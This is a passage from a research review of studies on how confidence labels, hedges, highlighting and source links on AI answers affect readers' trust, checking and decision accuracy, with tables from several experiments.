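Warren and colleagues held their eight interviews with Americans aged 16 to 29 in March 2025. The mock-ups showed a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects, with marks such as "high confidence" or 85%. Interviewees variously read the marks as a probability, a share of the response, a sign of double-checking, or a measure of how closely the response followed its source. One thought a high figure meant "100% accurate to what the source said".

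How readers interpret a confidence label affects what they do with the answer. Suppose an answer about a drug carries an 85% label. Someone who reads it as a probability will think the answer is probably right but could be wrong. Someone who reads it as a share will assume that about 15% of the answer is wrong and may look for that part. Someone who thinks it measures how closely the answer matches its source could trust an accurate copy of a mistaken web page. Someone who takes it as proof that the answer was checked has no reason to look any further.

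When each claim has its own label, readers are much less likely to mistake the label for the share of the answer that is correct. They could still take it as a measure of how faithfully the claim reflects a source, or as proof that the claim has been checked. Both mistakes may be more tempting if the provider scores claims by searching the web, because its software has then looked something up.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to "high" and "low" because numbers seemed more exact, although some found percentages vague without an explanation of where they came from. One said that if his health were at stake, he would want the figure to be 100%, which a calibrated system could almost never produce. He also suggested highlighting the parts of a response that most needed checking, which is similar to labeling individual claims.

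Admitting doubt can also make the assistant seem more honest. One interviewee saw low-confidence marks as an attempt to be open with users. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers, reports the same reaction to general warnings about AI errors. One respondent thought the warning made the AI seem aware of its limits, and trusted the information more as a result. A 60% label might therefore make a reader trust that claim less and all the others more.

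In May 2025 Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question, 77% said so for legal questions and 59% for everyday ones. But asking the AI for its confidence was among the least used ways to verify an answer, along with comparing several chatbots. Fourteen respondents always verified answers and 39 never did. Nearly everyone else chooses which answers to check, and a label could inform that choice.

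### How far a label moves opinion

In June 2025 the same researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each participant studied one screenshot, for at least 30 seconds, in which a chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. One wrong answer advised watering the plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw no mark and some saw only icons for sources. The rest saw a sign of high or low confidence in one of four formats:

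| Format | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Words under the answer | high confidence | low confidence |
| The same words in a prominent bubble | high confidence | low confidence |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Source icons plus wording in the answer | plant experts agree | not many sources agree |

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate) and also rated their trust in the chatbot. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

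The researchers assigned high and low confidence labels regardless of whether the answer was correct, so anyone who followed the labels would have done no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment can therefore show whether labels sway people, but not whether accurate labels help them.

The labels swayed people slightly. Perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 under high confidence and 3.62 under low confidence, while individual ratings varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. A randomly chosen person who saw a high-confidence label would give a higher rating than one who saw a low-confidence label about 55% of the time (splitting ties evenly), compared with 50% if labels had no effect. Even with a low-confidence label, the average rating was closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate".

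Right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, almost exactly the same difference as the arbitrary label made. The label's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so high confidence made wrong answers more believable too. If the two effects add up, accurate labels would have doubled the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers, from about 0.15 to 0.30. This is an extrapolation, and 0.30 is still small on a five-point scale.

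The format mattered very little. Before participants learned the truth, those who saw confidence in words trusted the chatbot most and those who saw percentages trusted it least, but format explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. No format differed significantly from having no mark. These averages combine high-confidence and low-confidence answers, so higher average trust doesn't make a format better. A good format would lead readers to rate high-confidence answers much higher than low-confidence ones. For perceived accuracy, the size of this gap did not differ significantly among the four formats.

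Warren and colleagues found that people were more sceptical of medical answers whatever the label. They also suggest that labels had weaker effects on these answers, but their statistics on perceived accuracy don't support this, since they found no significant interaction between confidence and topic.

### After a confident error

Learning whether the answer was right affected trust far more than any label did. Trust rose by an average of 0.45 points when the answer turned out to be right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. It fell furthest when a wrong answer had a high-confidence label, while a low-confidence label on a right answer did less damage. One interviewee had predicted that a confident error would make him "very mad" and that he would probably not use AI again.

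The extra loss of trust from a confident error was small compared with the loss from being wrong at all. Part of that extra loss may have occurred because people who saw high confidence started with slightly more trust to lose. Warren and colleagues still conclude that cautious labels may be the better choice. If so, providers have a reason to understate confidence, but labels that are always too low are also miscalibrated.

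The participants saw only one answer each, so they couldn't learn how reliable the labels were. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues describe a game in which players could learn this over 50 rounds. An AI agent named the capitals of little-known countries, sometimes with certainty and sometimes with doubt, and the players decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. For one group, five of the early answers were certain but wrong. For another, five were doubtful but right. In the later rounds, where the wording matched the truth, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second group 98%. The groups had only 25 people each, but the result suggests that confident errors can make people use the labels less well even after the labels improve. Similarly, some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) noticed that the AI's certainty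 did not always match the quality of its answers, and became less willing to rely on it.

### What models know and what readers think they know

Without labels, readers get very little of a model's information about its own reliability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much they get. The UC Irvine summary on long explanations describes the same study. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants could not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers had calculated from token probabilities.

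The main experiments had 301 participants. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
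| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the exam questions they were badly overconfident. Readers who rated their own knowledge of the subject highly did little better than the others. For GPT-3.5, their AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

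The researchers compared long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) with short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare statements (about nine words). People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but they were no better at spotting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. Readers' confidence in a long, fluent answer therefore depends on its length as well as its label.

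Wording had a strong effect on the probabilities people gave to answers. These were lowest for answers that began with "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure", and highest for "I am sure". The last column of the table estimates readers' AUROC if a model always chose the phrase that matched its confidence. It is well above the AUROC for ordinary explanations, but below that of the model's own scores.

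Participants saw phrases chosen without regard to the model's confidence, and the researchers later kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match it, so no participant used a system that fitted its phrases to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between phrases to get good results on the same data, which makes the gains look larger than they would be in use. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and the ECE was 0.20, still better than with ordinary explanations.

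Another complication is that the models changed more than the opening phrase. When GPT-3.5 had to explain why it was unsure of a correct answer about two colliding carts, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, although they had stuck together. Readers may have responded to such reasons as well as to the stated confidence, whereas a label would give them only the confidence.

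Participants got better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers didn't improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. Matched wording helped them recognize doubtful answers, but they didn't know the right ones. A reader who can search the web is better placed to find them.

Steyvers and colleagues found a much stronger effect of stated confidence than Warren and colleagues did, probably largely because the experiments were designed differently. Participants in the Steyvers study saw 40 answers and could compare "I am sure" with "I am not sure", while those in the Warren study saw one screenshot and had nothing to compare it with. The Steyvers study also put the confidence phrase at the start of the answer, not below it. Labels on individual claims would let readers compare within a single answer,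 where a 60% label might appear beside several at 98%, so they could have more influence than the single-screenshot experiment suggests. Neither study tested this.

### Numbers, words and colours

The study *U-Lens* (2026) divides the ways of showing uncertainty in long AI answers into numbers, graphics and words. An auditor can compare numbers directly with the share of claims that are true, but numbers can also suggest more precision than the provider has. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people treat multiples of five as approximate and other numbers as exact, so 87% seems more precise than 85%.

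Rounding labels to the nearest five percentage points would avoid false precision, but it would remove the distinctions that matter most for accurate models. A label of 93% would become 95%, and 99.7% would become 100%, a level of certainty nobody can promise. Some readers also have trouble with percentages in any form.

Words are easier to read but much vaguer. People understand "possible" as anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to research that Ulmer and colleagues review. The meaning also depends on the subject. In one study, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. If an assistant marked two side effects of a drug as "possible", readers might therefore think the more serious one was more likely. Some official bodies try to solve this by assigning a range of probabilities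 to each word, but this works only if readers know the ranges.

Verbal hedges are also easy to lose when text passes through another AI system. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), hedged language became more assertive as AI systems passed scientific texts from one to another. Readers rated the resulting texts 0.6 to 0.9 points more credible than the originals on a seven-point scale. The same could happen when a user pastes a hedged answer into a second assistant for a summary, and percentages might disappear just as easily.

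Colours let a reader quickly find the doubtful parts of a long answer. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs in two experiments with 208 people. Participants preferred and trusted the version that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, and found it easier to check for accuracy than plain text. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) reports similar results for colouring every phrase, using answers and scores that the researchers wrote by hand.

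The aim is for readers to trust true claims more and false ones less, so more trust overall is not necessarily an improvement. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) found that hiding doubtful content could increase trust in answers, but hiding it also gives readers less information. Colours can show only a few levels of confidence, and colour-blind readers may confuse them. They also need a key, because a reader could not otherwise know whether orange meant a 70% chance of being true or, as in Bard, that Google had found nothing relevant.

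None of these experiments compares all three formats on individual claims, so the best format is unclear. A sensible design might colour the doubtful claims and show the percentage next to them, since colour helps readers find a claim and an auditor can test whether the percentage is accurate.

### What readers conclude from a missing label

A provider could reduce clutter by marking only doubtful claims, but readers would then be more likely to believe the unmarked ones. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) showed this with news headlines. When some false headlines carry warnings, people may assume that the others have passed a check.

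Their first study had 5,271 participants, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning reduced the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases were about a third the size of the warning's effect.

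In the second study, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. One group saw no stamps. In the second group, 12 of the 16 false headlines had a red "FALSE" stamp. The third group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The table gives the share of headlines that people would consider sharing:

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
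|---|---|---|---|
| False, with stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines were stamped, sharing fell by 13.7 percentage points for stamped false headlines and rose by 6.4 points for unstamped ones. At those rates, warnings reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they cover at least 32% of them, since 6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7) = 0.32. Although the researchers had told this group that an unstamped headline might be true or unchecked, 38% thought that unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. Stamping true headlines as well reduced that share to 16% and eliminated the increase in sharing of unstamped false headlines.

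The inference is often reasonable. Of the 20 unstamped headlines that each person in the second group saw, 16 were true, or 80%, compared with half of all the headlines. The same logic applies to claims in an AI answer. If a share *a* of claims are true, and a warning marks a share *h* of the false ones and *f* of the true ones, then

P(true | no mark) = a(1 − f) / [ a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − h) ]

The share of unmarked claims that are true is higher than *a* whenever the warning marks a larger share of false claims than of true ones. In the earlier example of 40 claims, with *a* = 0.95, *h* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, it is 98.3%. Readers would therefore be right to trust the unmarked claims a little more.

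If only doubtful claims were marked, readers would misjudge statements that the software had never scored, such as the ambiguous sentences that Claimify discards, because these would look the same as claims that had scored well. Labeling every scored claim would make the difference visible, as the "TRUE" stamps did, but would add a few dozen labels to a long answer. A provider could instead leave only the high-scoring claims unmarked, with one mark for doubtful claims and another for unscored statements.

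A search found no experiment that labels some claims in an AI answer and measures belief in the others. The nearest evidence on AI-generated content comes from studies of labels on images and headlines. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw labels on AI-generated images were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images. The researchers contrast this with an earlier study of AI labels on headlines, which found no such effect. Both kinds of label concern the origin of the content, not its truth, so neither result establishes whether confidence labels on some claims would change belief in the unlabelled ones.

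For AI answers, the closest evidence comes from another part of the work by Zhou and colleagues, in which 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer. They chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or used a plain opening such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. No comparison group saw only plain openings, so we can't tell whether the doubtful openings made the plain ones more credible or whether people take any plain statement as certain. Either way, readers would probably treat an unlabelled sentence as one the assistant was sure of.

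## Whether labels change checking, reliance and decisions

Warren and colleagues measured what people thought of an answer after seeing a confidence label. Behavioural experiments instead measure how often people accept wrong answers (over-reliance), how often they reject right ones (under-reliance), whether they check the answer elsewhere, how many of their final decisions are right, and how long people take. A label can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

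Suppose readers put 100 yes-or-no questions to an assistant that gets 80 right, and anyone who rejects an answer gives the opposite one. The numbers are invented:

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 76 | 16 | 80 |
| Labels that make readers warier of everything | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Labels that help readers spot errors | 76 | 10 | 86 |

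In the second row, over-reliance falls from 80% to 50%. Readers catch six more errors but also reject six more right answers, so the number of right decisions stays the same. If a study reported only over-reliance, this result would look like a success. Open questions are harder still, because a reader who rejects a wrong date still has to find the right one. If readers found the right answer for only half of the wrong ones they rejected, the first row would have 78 right decisions and the second would have 75.

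For yes-or-no questions, labels raise final accuracy only if

(1 − a) × w > a × r

where a is the share of the assistant's answers that are right, w is the fall in acceptance of wrong answers, and r is the fall in acceptance of right ones. At 80% accuracy, w has to be more than four times r. At 95% it has to be more than 19 times r. Most of the experiments below used an AI that was right half the time, where w only has to be larger than r.

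### Marks on answers, steps and words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* is the experiment closest to claim-level labels. Its 192 participants, all Americans with a degree and no medical job, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, they saw an answer that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had written in advance. Four of those answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search Google in a panel on the same screen.

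The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no marks. Another saw a bar showing the uncertainty rating the model generated for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked a central claim to the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The last group saw the answer's words shaded red, darker where the model had given a word a lower probability.

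| Marks | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy | Final accuracy if the AI were 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 81% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 75% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 80% |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 86% |

None of the differences in measured accuracy was statistically significant. Word marks raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and agreement rose about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Most words in an answer carry little or no shading, so readers may have assumed the pale text was reliable. The increase could also be due to chance, because the study tested about a dozen outcomes.

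Step marks left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched Google on 25%, down from 34%. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram in place of an outside check.

However, people who saw step marks searched more often when the AI was wrong (34% of questions) than when it was right (16%). The groups with word marks or no marks showed no significant difference. Searching more selectively still didn't lead to better decisions, perhaps because the questions were so hard. One participant who said they had searched carefully and felt very confident got half of them right.

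The last column of the table recalculates the results by changing only how often the AI is right and keeping people's acceptance rates the same. Word marks then score highest, because agreeing more often helps when the AI is usually right. (Accepting every answer would give 95%.) So extra agreement, which looks harmful or useless in this experiment, could be an advantage with a better model. The column isn't a forecast, because people would probably treat a more accurate assistant differently.

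The experiment can't show that the size of the marked unit caused any of these effects, because each group saw scores from a different method as well as a different display. The model stated its own uncertainty for whole answers and for steps, and the step scores were then corrected further. The word marks came from token probabilities. A diagram of arguments might also discourage checking even without percentages. The researchers reply that each level of detail calls for its own method in practice, and that forcing one method on all of them would create artificial displays and put some at a disadvantage. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare designs that companies might build. To isolate the effect of detail, researchers could score every claim by one method, then show one group the separate scores and another group the average.

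The scores were also poor, because the researchers deliberately left most of the model's overconfidence uncorrected to reflect what current systems might display. The experiment didn't include calibrated labels on single claims, which could produce different behaviour.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

An earlier experiment found a clear benefit from a much simpler sign of doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw AI answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Half of the answers were right. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned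 the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Final answers right | Did their own web search | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% | 2.13 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 2.10 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% | 2.03 |
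| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 1.57 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points. The gain from impersonal hedges was smaller and not statistically significant. The group without AI had the highest accuracy and spent the least time.

Random hedges can't show people which answers are wrong. They most likely helped by prompting people to do their own searches, which were a better source than the AI. The AI was right half the time, whereas people who relied on their own searches were right about three-quarters of the time. Within the first-person group, people searched for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. If the AI had usually been right, prompting more searches could have lowered people's accuracy.

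The researchers' exploratory figures allow a rough estimate of when a hedge pays. In the first-person group, a hedge cut accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions the AI got right, and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the AI got wrong. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the hedge helps when

8.4 × (1 − p) > 3.0 × p

which means when p is below about 0.74. For impersonal hedges the same calculation gives 0.57. Both thresholds are imprecise, but they suggest that doubt should be attached only to answers that really are doubtful. A warning on a claim that is 95% likely to be true would cost more right decisions than it saved.

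First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, which gives providers a commercial reason to avoid them. Kim and colleagues favour testing such expressions with users before release and advise regulators against "blanket requirements on uncertainty expression" until there is more research.

The newer study used a similar design and questions from the same medical collection but found no such gain, possibly because people in it checked more without prompting. Those who saw no marks reported doing their own search on about half of the questions, compared with an estimated 19% in the 2023 experiment. The two figures come from different statistical models, but the gap is large, and people who already check often have less to gain from a sign of doubt. Public awareness of AI errors had grown by the time of the newer study, and the Google panel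 on the screen may also have encouraged searching.

Hedges also have much less influence when readers can see the rest of the answer. When Zhou and colleagues showed people only the opening words, 4% chose to rely on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% on "I'm pretty confident it's". In the medical experiment, people gave the same answer as the AI 73% of the time even when its response began with a first-person hedge. Some would have reached that answer without help, but the explanation and links probably persuaded many others.

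### Disclaimers, highlighting and explanations

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school entrance exam and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first without help and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, so the researchers could see who changed their mind. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

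One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it. A third saw improbable words highlighted in red or pink. The last saw an argument for an answer that never stated the answer itself. These are the results on the logic questions, for people whose first answer differed from the advice:

| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
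| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a general disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points. It also appears to have reduced acceptance of right advice by 14 points, though this drop was not statistically significant. This resembles the second row of the invented example, where readers become warier of everything. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between plain advice and any of the three alternatives.

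Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted, from 1.17 to 1.62. This is weak support for disclaimers, because the improvement didn't appear in the jar task. The disclaimer was the same under all the advice, so it could help only by making people read more carefully. Most assistants already carry a similar warning.

Participants also judged their own decisions poorly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrongly following or wrongly ignoring the advice than after making the right choice. Highlighting made participants rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and spend longer on it.

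A provider might try to make a label more useful by adding an explanation, but explanations can persuade people of wrong answers as well. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve, each with an AI answer to judge. Half of the answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each group. The acceptance rates below for wrong answers follow from the accuracy figures that the researchers report:

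| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

An argument in favour of an answer made people more willing to accept it whether it was right or wrong, though the increase was larger for right answers. When people saw arguments on both sides, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The groups were too small to show how large these effects are, but the result suggests that any explanation beside a label should include reasons to doubt the answer.

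### Where highlighting helped

Marking individual facts succeeded most clearly in a car-buying task. In an experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people used an AI search tool built on GPT-3 to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The tool marked a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For one group, it also marked the other measurements green.

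For the first two pairs of cars, the tool gave mostly correct figures with high confidence, and people did well with or without colours. For the third pair, the first response often contained a wrong figure with low confidence. Only 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green marks.

The improvement came mainly from extra searches. Among people who asked for the full comparison in their first query, 15 of the 31 shown colours asked a useful follow-up question about the third pair, compared with 2 of the 19 not shown colours. About half of those shown colours still did not follow up.

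The researchers made the task unusually favourable to labels. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so errors usually carried a red mark and asking again produced the right figure. An ordinary assistant may repeat its mistake, or state it with high confidence.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) isolates the effect of where marks are placed. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs containing errors, all written by OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. Each programmer worked on one program without marks, one with improbable code highlighted, and one with highlights on code that people were likely to edit. To identify the likely edits, the researchers had six other programmers correct the same code first, and marked whatever at least four of them had changed. The two kinds of highlighting covered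 almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

Highlighting the code that people were likely to edit helped them finish faster, while highlighting code that the model rated improbable brought no benefit. One program added an unwanted "0" to every result. The likely-edit version highlighted only that "0", and deleting it was enough to pass all the tests that participants could run. The probability version highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

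Marks based on other people's corrections of the same code are close to an answer key, so they indicate what labels could achieve at best. Even so, with the "0" removed, the program still failed in one unusual case that the tests didn't cover, and the marks didn't flag it.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Task | What the marks followed | How people could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
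| Car search | Model probability, in a task designed so that it usually matched errors | Ask again | Accuracy about doubled on the hard choice |
| Code, likely edits marked | Other programmers' corrections | Run tests | Faster work |
| Code, improbable text marked | Token probabilities, a poor guide to the errors | Run tests | No benefit |
| Medical questions, first-person hedges | Chance | Open links or search the web | Accuracy up nine points |
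| Medical questions, marks at three levels | Uncalibrated scores | Open links or search the web | No reliable change in accuracy |
| Logic questions, improbable words marked | Token probabilities | Reason it through | No significant change in accuracy |

The evidence is strongest that the accuracy of the marks matters. In the coding study, the same people worked under all three conditions, and the two kinds of highlighting differed mainly in which parts of the code they marked. Random hedges are an exception because they helped without being accurate, but the AI in that case was wrong half the time and people could do better by searching.

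Ease of checking probably matters too, although none of these studies varied it on its own. Checking the cars took one more query, and the programs had tests. Bo and colleagues chose questions that people couldn't answer with a search engine, so readers who saw a red word could check it only by their own reasoning. If ease of checking does matter, a low score on the year of Marie Curie's Nobel Prize should be more useful than a low score on a diagnosis, because a reader can look up the year in seconds but may need a doctor to check the diagnosis.

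The effect of stakes is unknown. Participants answered medical questions about strangers, and the largest possible bonus in the study of disclaimers and highlighting was 26 cents. People with a sick child might check every doubtful claim, or they might be too worried to weigh percentages.

There is little evidence on expertise. The programmers knew the language they were correcting and the medical studies used lay readers, but the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem. The model's reasoning or a summary of it seemed to help most with familiar problems. Arguments on both sides helped most when people doubted that they could solve the problem themselves. Experts may be able to use a score alone because they already know what could be wrong, while beginners also need that explained.

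### What readers want at a doubtful passage

*U-Lens* began with a study in which 12 young adults, all daily users of AI, read long answers and marked whatever seemed doubtful. They marked single dates and names, whole sentences, whole passages and contradictions between sentences, and sometimes couldn't tell whether they were uncertain.

They wanted to handle different kinds of doubt in different ways. Most would search the web to check a name or a date. They preferred to ask the model to explain a statement that was vague or used an unfamiliar term. If a whole passage seemed unreliable, they would have the model rewrite it, compare it with another model's version, or give up on it. They ignored some doubts because the point was minor or hard to check.

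A percentage gives readers little help in choosing among these responses. The readers also wanted to know why a passage was uncertain and where the information came from. Several didn't want to see every score. One suggested starting with the parts below 30% or 40%, and preferred to keep confidence information hidden until a reader asks for it.

The researchers then built a system along these lines and tested it with 18 people. Each person checked two long answers before handing them to an imaginary teammate, and could make only five checks per answer. For one answer, they saw a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. For the other, they saw a ranked list of doubtful parts, with an explanation of what might be wrong and a suggested way to check it. The sentence labels and most of the ranking used the same scoring method.

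| | Labels on sentences | Ranked list with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Correct judgements on the checked text | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. With plain labels, people wasted about a third of their checks. Some said that too many sentences had low ratings, so they had to decide for themselves where to start. The extra guidance saved time and effort, but it didn't clearly make people better at deciding what was true. The comparison had no group without labels, so it can't show whether sentence labels are better than none. The researchers also avoided answers with almost no errors. With a more accurate assistant, people using either design would probably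 check more claims that turn out to be true.

Six people worried that the ranked list broke up their reading, and some paid little attention to text outside the marked parts. If an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, one participant said, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Research on headlines without warnings would predict this behaviour, which occurred here even though people found the display helpful.

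### Repeated use

These findings come from short experiments, whereas people would see legally required labels every day for years. The typical session lasted about 10 minutes in the study of disclaimers and highlighting, 20 in the study of hedges, and 24 in the comparison of answers, steps and words.

People may stop noticing labels over time. Bo and colleagues suggest that users may develop alarm fatigue, in which they learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded, and that disclaimers may work best on new or occasional users. Their experiment was too short to test this.

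The risk grows as assistants improve. When half of the answers are wrong, as in most of these experiments, a reader who checks a doubtful one often finds an error. With a more accurate assistant, most of the marked claims are true, as in the earlier example of 40 claims. Readers might reasonably check less often, and they would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

Experience could also make labels more useful. A person who sees hundreds of them can learn how often claims labelled 70% are wrong, just as players in the 50-round game about capital cities learned when to rely on the AI. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how accurate the labels are and how many readers see. A provider could find out by showing labels to a random share of its users for several months and recording whether they keep opening sources after a low score.

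## Sources, withholding and rewording as alternatives to labels

A confidence label leaves the reader to decide what to do about a doubtful claim. A provider could instead link the claim to evidence, delete it, or replace it with a vaguer claim that is more likely to be true. The reader then doesn't have to interpret a probability, although the provider can use the same confidence scores that labels would be based on to decide what to delete or reword.

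### How sources affect reliance

Links to accurate sources can make people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Each question came with a ready-made answer from an imaginary assistant, and half of the answers were wrong. An answer could have an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last column again assumes a more accurate assistant but the same acceptance rates.

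| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy if the AI were 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 71% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 77% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but assistants nearly always explain their answers, so the fairest test of a duty to cite is to compare the second row with the last. In that comparison, sources raised acceptance of right answers by about two points and cut acceptance of wrong ones by about six, though people still accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong answers.

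Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and overall participants opened links for 26% of the answers that had any. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT did so for 64%, perhaps because they knew they were being observed. Neither figure measures everyday use. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, cites an experiment by Knor and colleagues on political searches, in which sources didn't make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer.

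Even people who opened a source often missed the assistant's errors, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

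### Whether a citation supports its claim

Kim and colleagues checked that all their links led to real and relevant pages, which an ordinary assistant can't ensure. They cite research from 2023 which found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations or made statements their sources didn't support, and that ChatGPT invented medical references. Assistants have changed too much since then for those findings to show how often a citation supports its claim today.

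A cited page can be real and relevant without supporting the claim it is cited for. An article about Marie Curie's 1911 chemistry prize would look like a good source for the false statement that she won the physics prize that year. A reader who saw "Curie", "Nobel Prize" and "1911" on the page might not check which prize it was.

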